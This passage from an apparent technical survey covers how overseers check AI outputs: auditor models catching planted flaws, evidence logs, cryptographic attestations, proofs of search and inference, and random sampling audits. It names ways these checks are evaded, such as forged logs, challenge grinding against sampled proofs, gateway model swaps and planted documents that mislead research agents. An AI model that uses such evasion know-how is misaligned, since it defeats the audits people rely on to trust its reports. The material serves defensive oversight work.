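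Luo and colleagues tested how well an auditor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four flaws in AI-generated projects. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor read either a project's paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Caught: paper alone | Caught: with logs and code | False alarms: paper alone | False alarms: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
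| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The auditor's overall accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% with the logs and code. False alarms would still be a burden. If 100 of every 1,000 papers had a flaw, this auditor would catch about 78 and wrongly flag about 270 of the 900 sound ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. The researchers also planted some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, so those cases may differ from flaws that arise naturally.

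A newer auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had better-organised logs and did much better. The logs came from DiscoveryAgent, an AI research system that saves each query, its results and the state of the code at every step. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and changed 25 of them to make the results look better than they were. They scored auditors by F1, which is 1 when the auditor finds every false claim and flags no true ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the logs and 0.268 with the report alone.

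The same model scored lower on the logs of two other systems, partly because the evidence was scattered. In the report from one of them, Kosmos, the researchers had changed the reported coverage of one type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the obvious summary file only referred to another file, which contained the correct figure.

In all of these tests, the false claims contradicted a correct log. If the star data itself had been wrong, the report would have matched the log, leaving the auditor no discrepancy to find.

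Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and an AI assistant for searching them. The four with the assistant reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors, an average of 3.5 per person. The other four reported 21 problems, of which one matched. The difference is large, but its true size is very uncertain with only four people per group, and the records may have been of little use without the assistant.

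One audit traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a download of test data that the system was not supposed to use, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the last saved state before the download, blocked access and reran the later rounds. An overseer can use a log in this way to spot a forbidden source, an old version or a missing passage without knowing whether the content is true.

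### Linking each claim to its evidence

Even a complete log may be too long for anyone to read, so some systems organise it around the claims in the final answer. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph from an agent's session records. A reviewer can start from a claim and follow links back to the files, commands and tests behind it. In one case study, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a single passing test run. The graph showed two separate runs, one for the main behaviour and a later one for an error case the agent had first overlooked.

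A model decides which records support each claim, so the links can be wrong, but the reviewer can check them against the original records. Kim and colleagues present two case studies and do not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter link that ordinary software can verify. For each claim, the software creates a receipt that combines fingerprints of the claim's exact words, the cited passage, the version of the source and the steps taken up to that point. In the drug review, a receipt could tie the words "no serious liver harm" to one sentence in version 2 of report 0731 and to the search in entry 212.

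The researchers tested the receipts by swapping parts between valid records, such as attaching one claim's evidence to another claim. The receipts exposed 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. An ordinary citation with a separate log exposed only 18% of the swaps that involved claims, because the citation and the log were each still valid.

A valid receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. The simplest support check in *Actions with Receipts* looks for shared words, and it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers designed to defeat it. A more thorough check still accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test. The receipts also depend on accurate recording, because a harness that falsifies the run as it happens would produce valid receipts for false events.

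### Privacy, volume and gaps

A log that keeps the exact text given to the model is a second copy of the patients' records, and the people who audit the AI may have no right to read it. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does. *aiAuthZ* deals with part of the problem by erasing the stored text after a set period and keeping the fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified. The officer could then prove that a search took place and confirm that the hospital's copy of a report matched the one the model read, but could no longer replay the search from the log alone.

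Logs can also be larger than the records they check. In the *Hearsay* experiments, the outside record was 2.78 times the size of the harness's own, largely because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each copy. A document store could avoid most of this duplication by saving each version of a report once and using its fingerprint to refer to it in later entries.

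Brueckner and colleagues list what their log leaves out in unusual detail. The log keeps only a shortened preview of tool inputs above 4 kilobytes and does not fingerprint files above 512 megabytes. It also omits software library versions and does not yet cover work on remote computers. The application marks any step that exceeds a size limit, so a reader knows that something is missing. Unmarked gaps, such as SWE-agent's dropped replies, are more dangerous. The pages that GPT-4o cited but were missing from its search log may be another example.

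A vendor may also offer a log that would not withstand a dishonest operator. *Beyond Training* found commercial technology for 15 of the 20 oversight mechanisms it assessed, but rated none of them adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act cover logs, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

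None of the three articles lists the query, the store version, the ranked results or the exact text passed to a model among the things to record, and none requires a hash chain or a second writer. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For this use, the log must identify the database searched and the input data that led to a match, but it need not include inputs that produced no match.

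These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

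The invented drug review might not belong to either group, since a tool that summarises safety reports for a company's own officer is not clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In that case, the Act would not require the operator to keep a retrieval log. Even if it did, the operator could delete the log after six months, and a rare side effect may take years to detect.

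## Cryptographic attestation of inputs

If one company runs the document store, the search service and the log, it could falsify all three consistently, and the safety officer would have nothing independent to compare them with. An attestation is signed or mathematically provable evidence that particular data arrived, or that a particular computation ran on it. It lets the officer rely on a chip maker, a notary or a mathematical proof instead of the company's word.

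### The building blocks

A commitment is a fingerprint of data, published in advance. If the operator publishes the fingerprint of the whole store on 8 March and removes a report on 9 March, the store will no longer match the fingerprint. When the data is easy to guess, such as a severity code, the operator has to mix in a secret random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise anyone could fingerprint "minor" and "serious" and see which one matches.

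A Merkle tree commits to many items at once and lets people check one of them without seeing the rest. Software fingerprints every item, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. For four reports, where each letter stands for a report's own fingerprint, the calculation is:

```
root = hash( hash(A, B), hash(C, D) )
```

To show that report C is in the tree, the operator supplies the report along with D and hash(A, B). The officer recalculates the root and compares it with the published one. In a tree of 2,000 reports, the operator needs to supply only 11 fingerprints besides the report. A matching root doesn't show that the operator put every report into the tree.

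A digital signature, such as one in a provenance record, shows who vouches for a piece of data. Attestations usually add a nonce, a random number that the officer picks anew each time. Nobody could have signed that number beforehand, so the operator can't pass off an old signature as a new one.

Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its memory. The hardware fingerprints the program inside it and signs that fingerprint with a key that stays in the chip. If the officer knows the fingerprint of version 3.2 of the search program, she can use the signed fingerprint to check that the operator's machine ran that version and not a modified copy.

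A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For example, the operator could prove that the 40 reports it returned had the best scores in the store without disclosing anything about the other 1,960. Software produces the proof by turning the computation into equations that almost certainly fail if any step is wrong.

### A chain from the input to the answer

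Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run language models inside secure hardware and link three attestations:

```
input commitment   = sign( hash(input), nonce )
model measurement  = sign( hash(model weights), nonce )
proof of inference = sign( hash(instructions, input commitment,
                                model measurement, output), nonce )
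```

The weights are the model's parameters, so their fingerprint identifies the exact model. The proof of inference includes the input commitment and the model measurement, so the operator cannot later claim that the answer came from a different document or a better model.

To check the chain, the officer verifies the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, confirms the nonce and recalculates the fingerprints of any data the officer is allowed to see. For private data, Duddu and He assume that the owner has published a commitment to compare with. This would be awkward in the drug review because the hospital could publish the fingerprint of its original report, but the model reads a passage that software has cut out and reformatted, which has a different fingerprint. The cutting and reformatting would need their own attestations.

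Signing takes little computing time. In tests with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fingerprinting the weights took about a minute at startup. After that, hardware signatures and the fingerprints they cover added less than 0.2% to the running time. One signature can also cover a batch of answers to different users, and a Merkle tree lets each user check their own answer.

The same design searches a private database in an unusual way. The model reads every record in a fixed order, rather than retrieving a few, takes notes on anything relevant to the question and answers from the notes. The hardware then signs a statement that the model went through every record. This is meant to protect privacy, since someone watching the memory can't tell which records mattered, but it also means that no report is excluded by a retrieval cutoff. At the reported 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, one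 pass through the drug review's 2,000 reports would take one to two hours. The signature would show that the model had processed the liver-failure report, but not that it had noticed the liver failure. Duddu and He consider the method impractical above about 100,000 records.

### Signed responses from model providers

Most customers use a model through an API, a service that their software calls over the internet, and may not know which model is responding. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that imitate the official APIs. The audit found 17 such services mentioned in 187 research papers, and nearly 46% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of the model's identity.

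AEX is a proposed addition to existing APIs in which the provider signs the fingerprint of a request together with the fingerprint of its response. It also covers responses that arrive in pieces, so a customer can detect a missing ending. Guan states that the signature does not prove that the output is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions or documents, or that a particular set of weights produced the response. A provider could slip a misleading report into the context, and the signature would still be valid.

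Many requests also pass through a gateway, a company that forwards them to one of several model providers. A dishonest gateway can switch to a cheaper model or alter the reply. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, cite a study of 428 gateways that found malicious code inserted into returned tool calls. Their gateway runs in secure hardware and follows rules that the customer sets in advance, such as "start with provider A, and use B only if A times out". It then signs a record of each attempt and of the complete response, and the customer's software rejects the record if the gateway used B without trying A first.

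In a software test that sent one request at a time, the design added about 0.4 milliseconds of latency at the 95th percentile. A prototype on Amazon's secure hardware completed 30 live requests. The record can show which provider received the request and which model the gateway asked for, but not which model the provider ran, because the provider is outside the protected system.

### Web proofs and receipts

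When an agent downloads a page over an encrypted connection, it can confirm that the page came from the named website, but it can't prove this to anyone else. The agent and the website share the session keys, so the agent, or the company running it, could have forged the page.

A web proof solves this by bringing in a notary. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the agent's software and the notary each hold part of what they need to run the connection, so neither can complete it alone. To the website, the connection looks like an ordinary visit. The notary never sees the readable text, but it signs a commitment to the exchange. The agent's operator can then reveal selected parts, such as a drug warning on a regulator's page, and keep passwords hidden.

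The method needs no cooperation from the website, but it is slow in long conversations. With five commercial models, the first message took 16% to 77% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd message, a message took about two to eight times as long, because every request resends the whole conversation. The public notary in the tests also limited downloads to 16 kilobytes per session, which a long hospital report could exceed.

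For public data, a relay in secure hardware is faster than web proofs. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that fetches market prices through such a relay and uses web proofs for its calls to the model, which involve secrets. Decisions averaged 5.8 seconds with web proofs for the model calls and 4.2 seconds with the relay.

A web proof fails if the notary colludes with the agent's operator, and it doesn't show that what the website published is true. The tested system also doesn't guarantee that a page is current, so an operator could present last year's page as today's. The operator also doesn't have to disclose every proof. An operator could visit ten medical websites, obtain ten valid proofs and show the officer only the three from sites that describe the drug as safe.

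*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent contacts signs a receipt. The receipt records the action the service performed, the time, and fingerprints of the request and the result. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that outside witnesses also sign. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the fingerprint of the access token the agent used.

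Receipts from the services an agent calls would expose some of the gaps that a hash-chained log cannot. If the agent's software drops a search from its record, the search service's receipt would still be in the public log. But the receipt contains only fingerprints, so the owner needs a copy of the result to see its contents. Figuera also acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipt if it never calls a service, that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

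### Proving that a search ran correctly

A search service could sign a receipt for every query and still search badly. It might search less of the index to save money, rank a report lower because a sponsor dislikes it, or answer from an old copy of the store. In each case the officer would receive 40 plausible results, which might not reveal the problem.

Search software compares the query's vector, a list of numbers, with the passages' vectors and returns the closest passages. Comparing the query with every passage takes too long in a large store, so most systems use an approximate search that examines only the most promising part of the index.

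Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, prove searches of an index that groups similar items into clusters. The operator first publishes a commitment to a snapshot of the index, including a Merkle root that covers the clusters and their contents. Each search then follows five steps:

1. Measure the distance from the query to the centre of every cluster.
2. Choose a set number of the closest clusters.
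3. Build tables for estimating distances within those clusters.
4. Use the tables to estimate the distance to every item in them.
5. Return the closest items.

If the officer disputes a result, the operator produces a proof that these steps, applied to that snapshot, give exactly that list. Sorting is expensive to express as equations, so the operator sorts the items outside the proof and then shows that the sorted list contains the same items as the original. For original values x and sorted values y, the check is:

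(α − x₁)(α − x₂)…(α − xₙ) = (α − y₁)(α − y₂)…(α − yₙ)

Here α is a random number that the operator can't choose. Suppose the distances are 9, 3 and 7, and α is 20. Subtracting each distance from α and multiplying the results gives 11 × 17 × 13 = 2,431, and the sorted list 3, 7, 9 gives the same product. If the operator changes the 9 to an 8 in the sorted list, its product becomes 2,652 and the check fails. The real system draws α from such a large range that a false list has almost no chance of passing. The operator then only has to show that the returned items are in order and that none of the others is closer.

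This shortcut, with a similar one for looking up values in the tables, cut the proving time in the largest test from 527 seconds to 24. That test covered an index with room for 65,536 items and needed 447 gibibytes of memory. Checking the proof took 11 milliseconds. The operator needs to produce a proof only for searches that someone challenges. It can refuse, though, and the officer would have to decide in advance how to treat a refusal.

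*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a search was carried out correctly on a different kind of index, HNSW, which is more accurate and more common in large systems. HNSW links each item to some of its near neighbours, in several layers. A search starts at a fixed point in the sparse top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the query, dropping down a layer when no neighbour is closer. In the bottom layer, which contains every item, the software keeps a shortlist of the closest items. It repeatedly looks up the neighbours of the closest item on the shortlist that it hasn't yet explored, adds them to the shortlist, and discards the furthest items.

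The operator commits to every vector and every link in the index. The proof then shows that the committed index contains every link the search followed and every vector it compared, that the distances are correct, that the search always moved to the closest candidate, and that no candidate it discarded was closer than those it kept. The computation required depends mainly on the length of the route and the vectors, and much less on the size of the index.

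| Collection | Numbers per vector | Time to prove one search | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M, 1 million items | 128 | 0.80 seconds | 16.5 kB | 40 milliseconds |
| BIGANN-100M, 100 million items | 128 | 1.98 seconds | 16.5 kB | 70 milliseconds |
| GIST1M, 1 million items | 960 | 36.66 seconds | 75.5 kB | 1.94 seconds |

These times are for collections of image data on a 96-core machine. Text search often uses longer vectors. When Avramov and colleagues built a complete system for answering questions from documents, the most accurate version took 13.3 seconds per proof. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. Delays this long would matter in a chatbot but hardly at all in a drug review.

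### What "correct" means for an approximate search

A valid proof shows that the software followed the published method on the committed index, but not that the results are the most relevant items in the store, because an approximate search can miss those even when it works as designed. For the table above, Avramov and colleagues chose settings that find the closest item for at least 90% of queries, so up to one search in ten could miss it and still come with a valid proof. In the more accurate of two V3DB settings, the closest of a million items came first for half of the queries, and for about 4% it was not in the top 100.

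The drug review's store may be small enough to search exhaustively rather than approximately. Comparing one query with 2,000 vectors of 384 numbers each takes 768,000 squared differences, and the largest V3DB proof already covered several million. An exhaustive search would check every report, although neither team has tested one in this setting.

A dishonest operator could also prepare the index so that an honest search never finds a particular report. In Atlas, the operator could commit to an index in which no links lead to that report. In V3DB, which fills half-empty clusters with blank entries, the operator could mark a real report as blank. In either system, the operator could give the report a vector that doesn't match its text. All of these would pass verification, because the proofs take the committed index as given. Avramov and colleagues treat the quality of the index as a separate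 problem that existing techniques could address.

The proof from Qiu and colleagues also doesn't cover how the software turned the officer's words into the query vector, or which snapshot is current. It would expose an operator who claimed to use the March index but used January's, but it can't show that March is the latest version. For that, the operator would have to announce each new commitment publicly.

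### Proving part of a model's computation

Proving that a large language model ran correctly is much harder than proving that a search did, because every answer involves billions of calculations. Grigor and colleagues estimate that a full cryptographic proof takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as the computation itself. They cite a proof that took about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters.

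Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work of proving a model's computation by proving only part of it. They split the computation into chunks, and the company running the model commits to the values that pass between them. After the company has committed, a random challenge determines which chunks it must prove. These always include the chunks containing the question and the final answer, so the company can't attach the proof to a different exchange.

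Proving 7 of TinyLlama's 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters. The largest test used Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Proving 5 of its 163 chunks took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, and verification took 46 seconds.

Three of those five chunks were random choices from the 161 in the middle. If one middle chunk was wrong, the chance of checking it was therefore 3 in 161, or 1.9%. In general, with *M* chunks to choose from, *b* of them wrong and *s* in the sample, the chance of including at least one wrong chunk is:

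*p* = 1 − C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*)

C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* chunks from *M*. Checking 20 chunks would raise the chance of detection to 12% if one chunk is wrong and 66% if eight are. Repeating the audit helps if the same fault is present every time. At 1.9% per audit, 37 independent audits would give a 50% chance of catching such a fault, but a single falsified drug review would be audited only once.

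The challenge, which selects the chunks to audit, has to come from outside the company. If software calculates it from the company's own commitments, the company can fabricate a value, see which chunks are selected and start again until the selection misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2, so the company would need only about 100 attempts, or little more than a second, to beat an audit that would normally catch the fabrication 99% of the time. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that an independent service record one set of commitments per request before anyone can know the challenge.

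Their system also proves the answer of a converted version of the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic because that is easier to express as equations. In a test on Wikipedia text, the converted model's first choice of next word or word fragment matched the original's about 85% of the time. A valid proof is therefore weak evidence of what the original model would have answered. All the measurements also used a test setup whose creator could forge proofs.

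### Cost and trust compared

Secure hardware can attest a large model with far less overhead than the other methods, and it is the only one that could plausibly cover every answer from a current system. Mathematical proofs are practical for searches but not yet for the largest models.

| Method | Reported cost | What the officer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model in secure hardware | Under 7% slower in benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, plus under 0.2% for signatures | The chip maker, the program and the machine's defences |
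| Full proof of a search | About 1 to 37 seconds in Atlas | The cryptography and the code that turns the search into equations |
| Full proof of a model | Roughly 100 to 10,000 times the original computation | The cryptography, the code and the conversion of the model |
| Sampled proof of a model | 21 minutes for 5 of 163 chunks | The same as for a full proof, and that the unchecked chunks are right |

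Researchers have repeatedly found ways to infer secrets from secure hardware through side channels, such as a processor's timing or memory use. Some attacks have extracted signing keys, and anyone with such a key could sign attestations for programs that never ran. The risk is greater when the operator is the suspect, because the operator usually has physical access to the machine. Duddu and He leave side channels out of their analysis, and Wang and Tian exclude physical attacks.

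Even a perfectly secure chip would sign for a faulty program. If the Pilsudski Institute's search tool had run in secure hardware, it would still have printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading only part of a document, and the message would have had a valid signature. The officer needs someone to review the code as well as check its fingerprint.

### What each attestation leaves open

Suppose the drug review used all of these methods: the hospital signs its report, the operator commits to the store, a proof confirms the search, and secure hardware confirms the model. The answer could still be wrong, because a clerk coded the liver failure as "minor" before the commitment and the model searched for "common side effects". The attestations would make it hard to alter the evidence afterwards, and they would preserve the query so that the officer could question it. Finding the report the query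 missed would take a separate search of the excluded pool.

| Attestation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the document store | Nobody has changed the store since the commitment | The store may already have been false or incomplete |
| Input, model and output signed together | This model produced this answer from this text | The text may be false, or someone may have chosen it to mislead |
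| Signed API response | The provider returned this response to this request | The provider may have added hidden instructions or documents |
| Gateway record | The gateway sent the request to this provider and asked for this model | The provider may have run a different model |
| Web proof | The named website sent these bytes | The website may be wrong, the page may be old, and the operator may have withheld other pages |
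| Receipt from a service | The service vouches for this request and this result | The service may lie, and other services may issue no receipts |
| Proof of a search | The results follow from the published method and the committed index | The index may omit or hide a report, and the query may be slanted |
| Sampled proof of a model | The selected chunks of the computation are correct | Any other chunk may be wrong, and the input may be false |

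## Sampling audits of the data that was used

To find out whether a genuine report is also true, the safety officer has to compare it with an independent source, such as the patient's hospital chart. Checking all 40 retrieved reports this way may take too long, so the officer might do a sampling audit, which means checking a few chosen at random. This works well only when errors are common, because a small sample is likely to miss rare ones.

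### The chance of missing every bad report

Let *n* be the number of items, *f* the number of bad ones and *b* the number the officer checks. As with the sampled proofs of a model's computation, the answer comes from counting the possible samples. A random draw makes all C(*n*, *b*) of them equally likely, and in C(*n* − *f*, *b*) of them every chosen item is good. The chance that the audit misses every bad item is therefore:

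*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

Suppose someone has altered 2 of the 40 reports and the officer checks 5. The first check misses both altered reports with a chance of 38 in 40, the second with a chance of 37 in 39, and so on:

38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 = 0.76

The audit misses every altered report about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the officer would have to check 31 of the 40 reports, which is not much less work than checking them all.

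| Altered reports among the 40 | Chance of missing them all with 5 checks | With 10 checks | With 20 checks | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 76% | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| 5 | 49% | 22% | 2% | 18 |

In a large collection, the number of checks needed depends much more on the share of bad items than on the total number of items. If the model had read 2,000 reports and 100 of them were altered, the officer would need to check 58 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered report. If only 2 were altered, the officer would need to check 1,553.

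### What a passed audit is worth

If all five reports turn out to be correct, the officer still has to decide how far to trust the other 35. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call the answer the predictive value of a pass: the probability that the whole set is reliable, given that the sample contained no errors. If *p* is the officer's confidence before the audit, then:

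predictive value of a pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

A reliable set always passes, and an unreliable one passes with probability *q*. If the officer starts out 50% confident that the set is reliable and thinks an unreliable set would contain two altered reports, five clean checks raise that confidence to only 57%. An officer who starts at 90% ends at 92%.

Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting the set makes sense only if the predictive value is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *L* is the loss from accepting an unreliable set and *V* is the benefit of accepting a reliable one. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the officer needs a predictive value of at least 90%. Starting from even odds, reaching 90% takes 27 clean checks out of 40.

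Adding true items to the data makes an audit easier to pass and a pass less informative. If the search returned another 40 accurate reports about headaches, the chance that five checks would miss both altered reports would rise from 76% to 88%. An operator could pad the evidence this way without adding any false statements.

Bańka and Chudziak tested how the size of a collection affects an audit, using claims that earlier researchers had labelled as supported or unsupported. They put two unsupported claims in each unreliable collection and simulated audits of five claims. As the collections grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of unreliable collections that passed rose from 22% to 88%, and the share of passing collections that were reliable fell from 82% to 53%. To keep the second share at 80% or more, an auditor would have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. When a fifth of the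 claims in unreliable collections were unsupported at every size, that share fell only from 82% to 76%.

The simulated auditor drew claims at random and never misjudged one, so these results had to follow the formula closely. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well a human auditor would do. However well a human would do, the number of checks should grow with the number of items, or the operator should limit how much material the system can use.

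### What random sampling assumes

The formula applies only if the 40 reports are fixed before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise the operator could wait to see which five the officer picked, then replace those with clean copies. A published commitment to the data prevents this. The operator must also have no influence over the draw, just as the challenge in a sampled proof has to come from outside the company.

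The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every error. Suppose the officer notices only 70% of the altered reports they check. With two altered reports and five checks, the chance of finding nothing rises from 76% to 83%. Even if the officer checked all 40 reports, there would be a 9% chance of missing both altered ones. Some kinds of error are also missed every time, since comparing a report with the hospital's copy never exposes a doctor's wrong diagnosis.

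Some checks give no answer. *Beyond the Text* (2026), an audit of research papers written by AI agents, tried to compare 188 papers with their code and data. For 92 of them, something essential was missing, usually a dataset or a saved model, so the auditors classed them as unverifiable instead of inconsistent. That is fair to the papers, but an auditor can't count such cases as passes. If two of the five hospitals never reply, the officer has completed only three checks, and the chance of missing both altered reports is 85%. A missing reply may also be a warning sign, because a hospital can't confirm an invented report.

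### When one report carries the conclusion

Giving every report an equal chance of being sampled makes sense when all reports matter equally, but often one matters far more than the rest. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 100 tasks and added false but credible-looking documents to their search results. The agents never adopted the planted conclusion without a false document, but a single one led them to adopt it in 54.7% of reports on average. Adding more false documents did not consistently increase the rate, and the position of the false document in the search results hardly mattered.

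Suppose the conclusion that the drug is safe rests mainly on one large trial. A random sample of five of the 40 reports would include that trial only 12.5% of the time. If the officer can identify the trial from the reasoning trace, the obvious plan is to check it first and draw the other four reports at random. This guarantees a check of the most important report and only slightly lowers the chance of checking each of the others, from 12.5% to 10.3%.

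An officer who knows only that the 10 cited reports matter more than the other 30 can use a stratified sample, which draws separately from each group. With four checks among the cited reports and one among the rest, the officer has a 40% chance of catching an altered cited report and a 3% chance of catching an altered uncited one. An importance-weighted sample gives each report its own probability of being checked, based on how much damage an error in it would do.

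When some reports are more likely to be selected than others, the auditor estimates the overall error rate by weighting each error by the inverse of its report's chance of selection. An error in a report that had a 1-in-30 chance counts as 30. Every group should have some chance of selection, since the officer may be wrong about which reports matter. In the InceptionRAG attacks, for example, the false conclusion depended on several planted documents that each supplied only a premise.

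The experiment by Zhu and colleagues also gives some evidence that checking items one at a time helps. Five models with search tools had each examined the false documents one by one and classed them all as misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents that later adopted the false conclusions. The comparison makes the separate checks look more reliable than they are, because the researchers kept only documents that all five models had caught. A second agent, which checked the finished report claim by claim while searching the same contaminated material, reduced the adoption of false conclusions but didn't eliminate it.

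### Checking one part of someone's case

So far, chance or an attacker has determined which reports are bad. A company that wants its drug approved can also choose what to tell the officer, knowing that the officer has time for only one check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models this problem with a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request whatever the facts are. The facts have two parts, and the listener can check at most one.

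Suppose the request deserves acceptance only if both parts are sound, and compare three companies. The first has two sound parts, the second has only part A sound, and the third has only part B sound. All three will say that both are. The officer will wrongly accept the second company if he checks part A, and the third if he checks part B. If he turns everyone away, he wrongly rejects the first. Under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision about each company therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle and use it to prove that particular rules are the best possible.

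Choosing what to check by coin toss can work better than any fixed rule. In a version of one of their examples, a company has three studies of a drug, each equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the drug deserves approval if at least two are sound. The officer asks the company to name two sound studies, tosses a coin to choose which one to check, and approves the drug if that study is sound. A company with two or three sound studies always gets approval, a company with one gets it half the time, and a company with none never does. The officer makes the wrong decision in 19% of cases, compared with 25% under the best rule without a coin toss.

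When a case has two parts, the listener needs at most a fair coin, and the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share δ of requests deserve acceptance, rejecting everything is wrong with probability δ. Checking a random part is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because an undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one part. The smaller of these two probabilities can't exceed one third. The listener doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because there is an equilibrium in which following it is the listener's best choice.

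The listener does not always need to check at random. If a request has two parts, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and deserves acceptance when the scores add up to at least 1, the listener should ask to see one score of at least two thirds. That rule is wrong a sixth of the time, compared with a quarter for a random check.

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies what a speaker gains by influencing what the listener checks. A seller knows which of a product's features are good, and a buyer can inspect one. In the paper's equilibria, the seller names the best few features, and the buyer inspects one of those at random and buys if it is good. The buyer knows that the named features are better than average, but within a certain range of prices still does best by inspecting one of them. Similar equilibria exist when the buyer can inspect several features.

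Ball and Gao also prove that, with a single check, the chance of acceptance can rise at most in proportion to the number of good features. If a company with 40 sound reports always wins approval, a company with 39 must win it at least 97.5% of the time. They cite Carroll and Egorov, who found the conditions on the speaker's interests under which one check can get the speaker to reveal the whole truth. A seller who wants a sale regardless of quality doesn't meet those conditions.

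An AI system's citations can steer an officer in the same way, even if nobody intends it. The system cites the 10 reports that were most useful for its conclusion, so finding no problems in one of them is weaker evidence about the other 30 than finding none in a report drawn at random from all 40.

### Random checks as a deterrent

In this theory, a speaker who lies can lose only the request. If the operator of the drug review would also be penalized, a small sample can discourage tampering that it would probably not catch. Five checks find at least one of two altered reports 24% of the time. If the operator keeps the gain unless caught, and being caught means both losing the gain and being penalized, tampering is no longer worthwhile when the penalty exceeds 3.2 times the gain. If altering a single report is enough, detection falls to 12.5% and the penalty has to exceed seven times the gain.

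The chance that an audit happens matters as much as its size. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an earlier paper by Bańka and Chudziak, treats the two as separate settings. If the officer audits only one review in four, the 24% falls to 6%, and the penalty has to be about 16 times the gain.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies a classic result about inspections to a model that solves tasks and a second model that audits it. If the auditor can choose how often to check, raising the solver's penalty for cheating reduces how often the auditor checks and leaves the solver's rate of good behaviour unchanged. Checking uses resources, so the auditor checks less when little cheating is expected, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

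An auditor can avoid this by committing to a rate of checks beforehand. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives efficient methods for calculating the best such policy, including when the budget is limited. Its examples are people who misreport information to get welfare payments or credit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* adds a hidden random review of outputs that the auditor didn't flag, to find what the auditor missed.

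None of this deters an honest mistake. The clerk who typed "minor" didn't expect to gain from it.

### Checking where confidence is low

If a model's output includes a measure of confidence for each item, an auditor can spend most of their effort on the least certain items. In the drug review, software might assign each incoming report a severity code and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a clerk might review the codes with low scores. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this while limiting the share of errors that escape review.

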